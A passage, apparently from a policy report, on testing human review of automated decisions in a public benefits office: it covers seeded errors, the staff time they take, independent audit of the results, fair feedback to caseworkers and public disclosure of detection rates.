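| Incidents and near misses | Every month, per 1,000 decisions | Any serious harm, or a repeated pattern |

If a second review or a check of an override takes ten minutes, and a seeded error takes 15 minutes to prepare, the weekly tests take 12.5 hours of staff time. Ordinary review takes 100 hours at six minutes a case, so the tests add about an eighth to the workload. A smaller office could spread the same tests over a longer period, but it would take longer to notice a decline.

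The office should repeat the seeded test whenever it changes the model, the screen or the caseload. It should also send some seeded errors through every layer and record which ones nobody caught. If a result triggers action, the office could require a second approval for the affected kind of decision, or return those cases to manual processing until it finds the cause.

The manager responsible for how many decisions are made shouldn't be the only person with the test results, because bad results would give her a reason to stop testing. An internal audit team that reports separately to senior management should run the tests and keep the data. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to rotate people in such supervisory roles so that they don't become too close to those they supervise.

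Each caseworker should get her own results as feedback, but the office should not discipline anyone over ten seeded errors. Ten cases are too few to judge someone fairly, and staff who fear discipline might override correct drafts to be safe. The provider needs the pattern of errors to improve the software, but not the claimants' names. Laux's proposal also calls for organisations to disclose how human oversight performs in empirical tests. A public office should include the detection rate, the share of wrong overrides and the number of cases behind each figure, so that claimants and their lawyers can judge how much to rely on a caseworker's approval.
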